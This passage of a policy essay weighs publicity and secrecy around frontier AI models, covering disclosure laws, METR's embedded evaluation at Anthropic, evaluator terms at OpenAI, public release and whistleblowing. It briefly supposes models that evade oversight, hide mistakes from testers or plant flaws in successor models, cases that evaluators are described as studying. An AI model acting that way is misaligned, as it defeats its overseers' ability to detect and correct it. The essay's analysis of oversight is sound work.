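Kant's test and second-order publicity give the most clearly different results for the American framework. Kant's test is whether officials *could* announce a policy, and they probably could have announced this one. Second-order publicity requires that people can read the rule now. A government that hides a reasonable rule out of habit passes Kant's test, but its citizens still can't check that the rule is reasonable.

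Kant's and Rawls's tests give different answers about the weeks when Mythos was unannounced, because Kant's concerns the company's purpose and Rawls's concerns what people were able to know. Anthropic may have had good reasons for keeping quiet, but they left a hospital manager no better informed. This is also why carelessness about the pace of research could pass Kant's test but not Rawls's second level.

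Unlike the others, consequentialists could think it wrong to restrict Mythos openly if the public would have been safer with access to the model. They could also think it right to build human-level AI secretly if the builders were correct about everything. They judge public knowledge by its effects in each case, so neither an announcement nor a published rule can settle for them whether a decision is right.

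The tests also differ in who can apply them. An outsider can apply Kant's test only by knowing why someone kept a secret, and the consequentialist's only by knowing what would have happened without the secrecy. Companies and governments rarely share either kind of information, which is why so many verdicts in those two columns include an "if" or a "probably". An outsider can much more easily find out whether a rule is public. By November 2026 anyone could establish that the White House had not published its framework, but only the officials who withheld it knew why.

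## Reports, outside evaluators and public release as ways to inform the public

A company that does not want to discuss its best model may still have to file a report on it, let an outside evaluator examine it, or eventually release it. Each route informs different people at a different time, and someone can block any of them.

The hospital is a good test case. Its managers would like to know in March that a company has a model unusually good at finding software flaws, but the company plans to sell only a weaker version, in the autumn.

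### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. AI Futures Notes explains that before these developers release a new model, they must publish a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risks and the part outside evaluators played. They must also publish a general plan for managing those risks. The plan has to cover internal use and the possibility that a model will get around the company's oversight.

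The public can therefore read how a company plans to manage internal use, but not what it finds when it carries out the plan. The company sends those findings to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidential summaries, usually every three months. Officials might learn something about the hospital's danger by the end of June. The managers would get a report in the autumn, and it would describe the weaker version.

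If a serious incident occurs, the company has 15 days to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of these incidents.

Companies write all these documents themselves. They may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why. California forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

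New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has the same requirements for reports before release and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models because its threshold is 10^25 calculations. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, including how they have used it to develop other models, but they must publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce serious risks. The detailed report is due when the model goes on the European market, and it is doubtful whether the code covers a model that never leaves the company.

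In all three places, releasing a model triggers the fullest report, which gives companies another reason not to release their best models. Eli Lifland, the forecaster who argued in AI Futures Notes against delaying public release, worries that rules like these will widen the gap between what companies use and what everyone else can see.

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The proposal would let the federal government see more of that work, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The duty would apply to internal use, so a company couldn't avoid it by never selling the model. But to inform the public, the government would also have to pass on what it learned, and the current administration has refused to publish even its own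 framework for testing models.

Publishing a report doesn't ensure that it is any good. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

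METR agreed with the conclusion partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research. The second reason was available only because the model was on sale. If the model had been used only internally, readers would have had little evidence beyond the survey.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Evaluators can examine a model before any law requires the company to publish a report on it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late, because a model could sabotage its successor while the model is still used only by the company's staff. A lot also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers everything the model does, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because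 it wants to do this kind of work, but the argument is sound.

The most detailed assessment so far is METR's study of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

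METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", meaning those that software or another model can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. METR estimated that scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make recent progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

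METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found no shortage of data or computing power that would stop the pace from rising further. But it understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

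Anyone can now read these conclusions, but METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz points out that the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that there aren't any. He suspects that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish.

METR had the right to disclose the effect of redactions, and it used that right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence is therefore a shallow secret, and people who want it know roughly what to ask for.

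METR had previously worked under worse terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review entirely. They had access only to the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing, but readers can learn about the veto only because METR published the review. If Anthropic had used the veto, the review might not have been published.

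### The terms at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its pilot assessment with OpenAI before starting it. The lab will check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's.

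| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 11 weeks | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts from training and testing |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether the company redacted anything important | The same, plus which requests for access OpenAI refused |
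| Who sees the full findings | METR's team and Anthropic | The above, in Transluce's case with OpenAI, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. The public knows least about these models, and Transluce will have access to at least one. Suppose Transluce's staff discover that this model hides its mistakes from testers. They can tell the board's committee, which is independent of OpenAI's management, but no one outside. They may still say that restrictions affected their conclusions.

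Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, including during internal use, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo also insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

Critics think these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

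OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair reason to start small but a weaker one for controlling who may talk, because managers may not think to list the employee most worth hearing.

### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

A reader who can't see an evaluator's evidence has to trust the evaluator's judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, accepts that outsiders must generally trust evaluators not to lie. But Cotra thinks that while the science is so young, outsiders shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' answers to hard scientific questions, so evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

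Cotra expects this to help companies learn one another's safety methods, which competitors can't easily share in private for social and legal reasons. It would also let scientists outside the industry join in, and they have less to gain from going fast. Finally, it would let everyone tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which is impossible if both publish only a single sentence about whether the risk is low.

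Cotra had not seen the unredacted version of METR's study, but she concluded from the published figures and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra could be wrong, but other readers can check her reasoning against the published evidence, which they couldn't do if only a verdict had been published.

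The companies have reasons for redaction that Cotra's argument doesn't remove. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) repeats the reasons given in the company's risk report, which are misuse and commercial sensitivity, and cites details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. Anthropic also made its redactions from METR's study to avoid helping other developers.

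Redaction conflicts directly with Cotra's hope that companies will learn from one another. If evaluators publish how a company monitors its models, rivals can copy the monitoring, which probably makes everyone safer. But rivals can also copy how the company divides its computing power between kinds of training, if evaluators publish that. Some of METR's evidence about research speed must have included details like these, because the best proof that a method works is often a description of the method. Redaction is therefore easier to defend in a study of research speed than in a study of whether safeguards failed.

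Redaction also makes the evaluators' own work worse. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes how METR prepared its earlier report on four companies. Every question needed an obvious link to the risk of models acting against their makers' wishes, so METR could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and press officers helped write the companies' answers. For months, only a tiny group within METR could discuss everything the companies had sent. When a wider group could discuss it, they raised many considerations the first group had missed.

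Her ideal is a world where outsiders can see nearly all AI research. She admits that this would destroy much of the companies' most valuable property and give up a large part of America's lead over China. METR has not fully met even the more modest standard. It publicly described its methods in an investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but did not publish its prompts or code.

As long as companies grant access voluntarily, an evaluator who demands too much may get none. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's study, but would accept them if there would be no study without them. He suggests that Congress ask to see the full version, using a subpoena if necessary. A subpoena would require the company to show Congress the evidence without publishing it for every rival to see.

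### Letting people use the model

A hospital manager may learn more from an afternoon with a model than from a long report about it. Lifland argues that full public release helps people understand what AI systems can do and makes society more aware of it. He thinks releasing a model only to chosen partners loses most of these benefits, because a few partners will try fewer things and tell fewer people.

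The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would make this a rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help develop a stronger one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that the model also be available to the public throughout the wait, so that no model could help build its successor until people had been using it for at least 90 days. A footnote in Lifland's essay had recommended much the same sequence for models that can do most or all of AI research.

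Suppose the company in the hospital example finishes its model on March 1 and spends two months adding safeguards. It could release the model on May 1 and start using it to build the next one on July 30. The hospital's managers, who would otherwise never learn about the model, would learn about it in May.

The company can still block release under this rule, but doing so would also block its own research. Patel thinks companies need that pressure because their incentives will otherwise push them toward secrecy. Preparing a model for customers takes staff away from research, and each impressive release may provoke the government or the public.

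#### Misuse

One objection to public release is that some models are too dangerous. A determined user might keep rewording a request until the model helped design a pathogen. Patel replies that a company whose safeguards are that weak shouldn't let the model build its successor either, just as someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park shouldn't leave it at home with the baby.

The reply works well for a model that might disobey, because if the company's monitors can't catch the model helping a terrorist, they probably can't catch it planting a flaw in the next model. It works less well for a model that does whatever its users ask. Such a model might be fairly safe with a thousand vetted employees and dangerous with a hundred million strangers. Misuse by customers is therefore an exception to Patel's claim that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset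 of those it must solve before using a model for research.

Lifland thinks delaying release reduces the risk of misuse in the near term, has unclear effects over the next one to five years, and is probably harmful after that, because society learns to defend itself through gradual exposure to stronger models. The kind of misuse also matters. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but a model can refuse to help with them without hindering many defenders. Lifland also considers having companies always keep public models well behind their internal ones, to give defenders a head start. This might work, but companies would lose a lot of money, and if the public suddenly got much stronger models, everyone would be unprepared.

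#### Faster rivals

Release also helps competitors, who can use a model for their own research or train their models on its answers. Lifland thinks this is plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but he guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Patel wants the waiting period to apply to the whole industry, so that no single company loses its lead by obeying. To address rivals abroad, he suggests the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research.

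This would protect the lead, but it would also hide the ability that matters most to his argument. People could use the model for three months without learning how well it builds other models. Similarly, if safeguards against hacking stop the public version from looking for software flaws, the hospital's managers can't learn by using it that the unguarded version would find dozens in their systems. Using a model doesn't reveal the abilities a company has blocked, so somebody still has to examine the unguarded version and publish what it can do.

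### Whether telling a few people is enough

Rahul Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) gives a general reason to doubt that we can avoid these difficulties through limited disclosure, in which evaluators, regulators or legislators know what the public doesn't. Sagar studied American state secrets and found that each kind of overseer lacks either information or independence.

Judges are independent, but they usually can't tell how much harm a disclosure would do, so they defer to officials who say they can. Legislators depend on the executive for much of what they know, and members of the president's party may prefer not to investigate. Because overseers also work in secret, the public can't tell whether they found nothing wrong or never investigated.

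California's officials don't depend on AI companies, but they receive summaries that the companies write. METR saw far more at Anthropic than any official is known to have seen, but it was there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it. METR meets the financial part of this standard well. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six staff now at Anthropic work in the company's offices on its equipment. An evaluator who wants to return also has a reason to please the company.

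Sagar's problem is less severe for companies than for governments. A government's executive branch keeps state secrets and also controls most of the rules for releasing them. A company doesn't control most of the rules for releasing its secrets, and a legislature can order it to admit evaluators it didn't choose. Those evaluators would be both independent and informed. The public would still have to judge evaluators it couldn't watch, but Cotra's remedy helps, because an evaluator who publishes most of the evidence earns some trust in what they say about the rest.

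### Employees who speak up

Sagar thinks that when official overseers fail, people inside the institution may be the only ones able to reveal a serious abuse. But he also thinks they may leak secrets out of a grudge or to serve a party's interests, and may know only part of the story.

He therefore sets conditions on disclosure. The secret should concern an abuse of power, the evidence should be clear and convincing, and any danger to the public shouldn't be out of proportion to the wrong revealed. Whistleblowers should disclose no more than they need to, and they should give their names so that others can judge their motives.

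Suppose an engineer knows that her company's model can shut down hospitals and that the company has warned nobody. Under Sagar's conditions, she should have test results, not just a rumour, and should reveal that the danger exists without revealing which flaw the model uses. Giving her name is the hardest condition to meet, because she may lose her job. Sagar recognises that fear of retaliation drives people to leak anonymously, which makes it harder for the public to judge the leaks.

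The first condition is also hard to apply to AI companies, because a company may break no law by hiding a danger. SB 53 partly solves this by protecting employees who have good reason to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. But it covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing such dangers, and only if they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority inside the company. The Anthropic and OpenAI employees who in November told a reporter about their fears went outside those channels.

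Whistleblower protection can help even if nobody ever blows a whistle. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* made this point in 2025, arguing that such protection makes deception more likely to come out. A manager tempted to soften a risk summary has to consider that anyone who read the original could report the change. This works best in large teams, because the manager has less to fear if only five people know about a model and all of them own shares in the company.

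### When limited disclosure would satisfy each theory

Kant's test, as Luban repaired it, applies to the purpose of the arrangement. A company could openly say, "We will show our evidence to an evaluator who can catch our mistakes, and keep the dangerous details from everyone else." If it announced that it was letting in an evaluator so that legislators would stop asking questions, it would defeat that purpose, because the legislators would have good reason to keep asking. An arrangement can pass only if it would still reassure people who knew its limits, including those on the evaluator's access. If people trust an evaluator only because they wrongly believe that it can talk to anyone in the company, announcing the real terms would justifiably destroy that trust.

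For second-order publicity, the company has to publish the terms beforehand, and the terms have to forbid some redactions the company would like to make. A right to redact "any non-public information" fails the second condition, because it covers everything the public doesn't already know. Anthropic's stated purpose of not helping other developers is narrower, and an outsider can dispute whether a particular deletion fits it. Someone other than the company should settle that dispute, as the earlier conditions on secrecy rules require. Transluce can take disagreements to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than taking them only to managers, but a body outside OpenAI and its foundation would be better still.

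Rawls's second level of publicity allows an evaluator to hold some beliefs on the public's behalf, but not others. An evaluator could confirm in confidence that a model can break into a certain brand of hospital equipment, and the public could reasonably rely on that while the manufacturer fixes the equipment. But if a company believes that AI has doubled the pace of its research, citizens need to know that it believes this, because they will use the information to decide what to study, whom to vote for and which laws to support. The evaluator has to publish such beliefs, along with how uncertain they are and enough evidence for a competent outsider to dispute them. METR's study came close to doing this in November.

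An esoteric consequentialist doesn't need these documents to be public if the results are good. She would ask whether the evaluators find mistakes that the company misses, whether they leak, and whether anyone who hears their warning can act on it. Suppose an evaluator finds in April that the model could shut down hospitals, but can tell only a committee that meets in June and has no power to stop the model's use. The evaluator has then prevented very little. If the committee can stop it the same day, the consequentialist may be satisfied even though the patients never hear about it. She would still want to know how often the committee had used that power, and whether anyone outside the company could find out if it hadn't.
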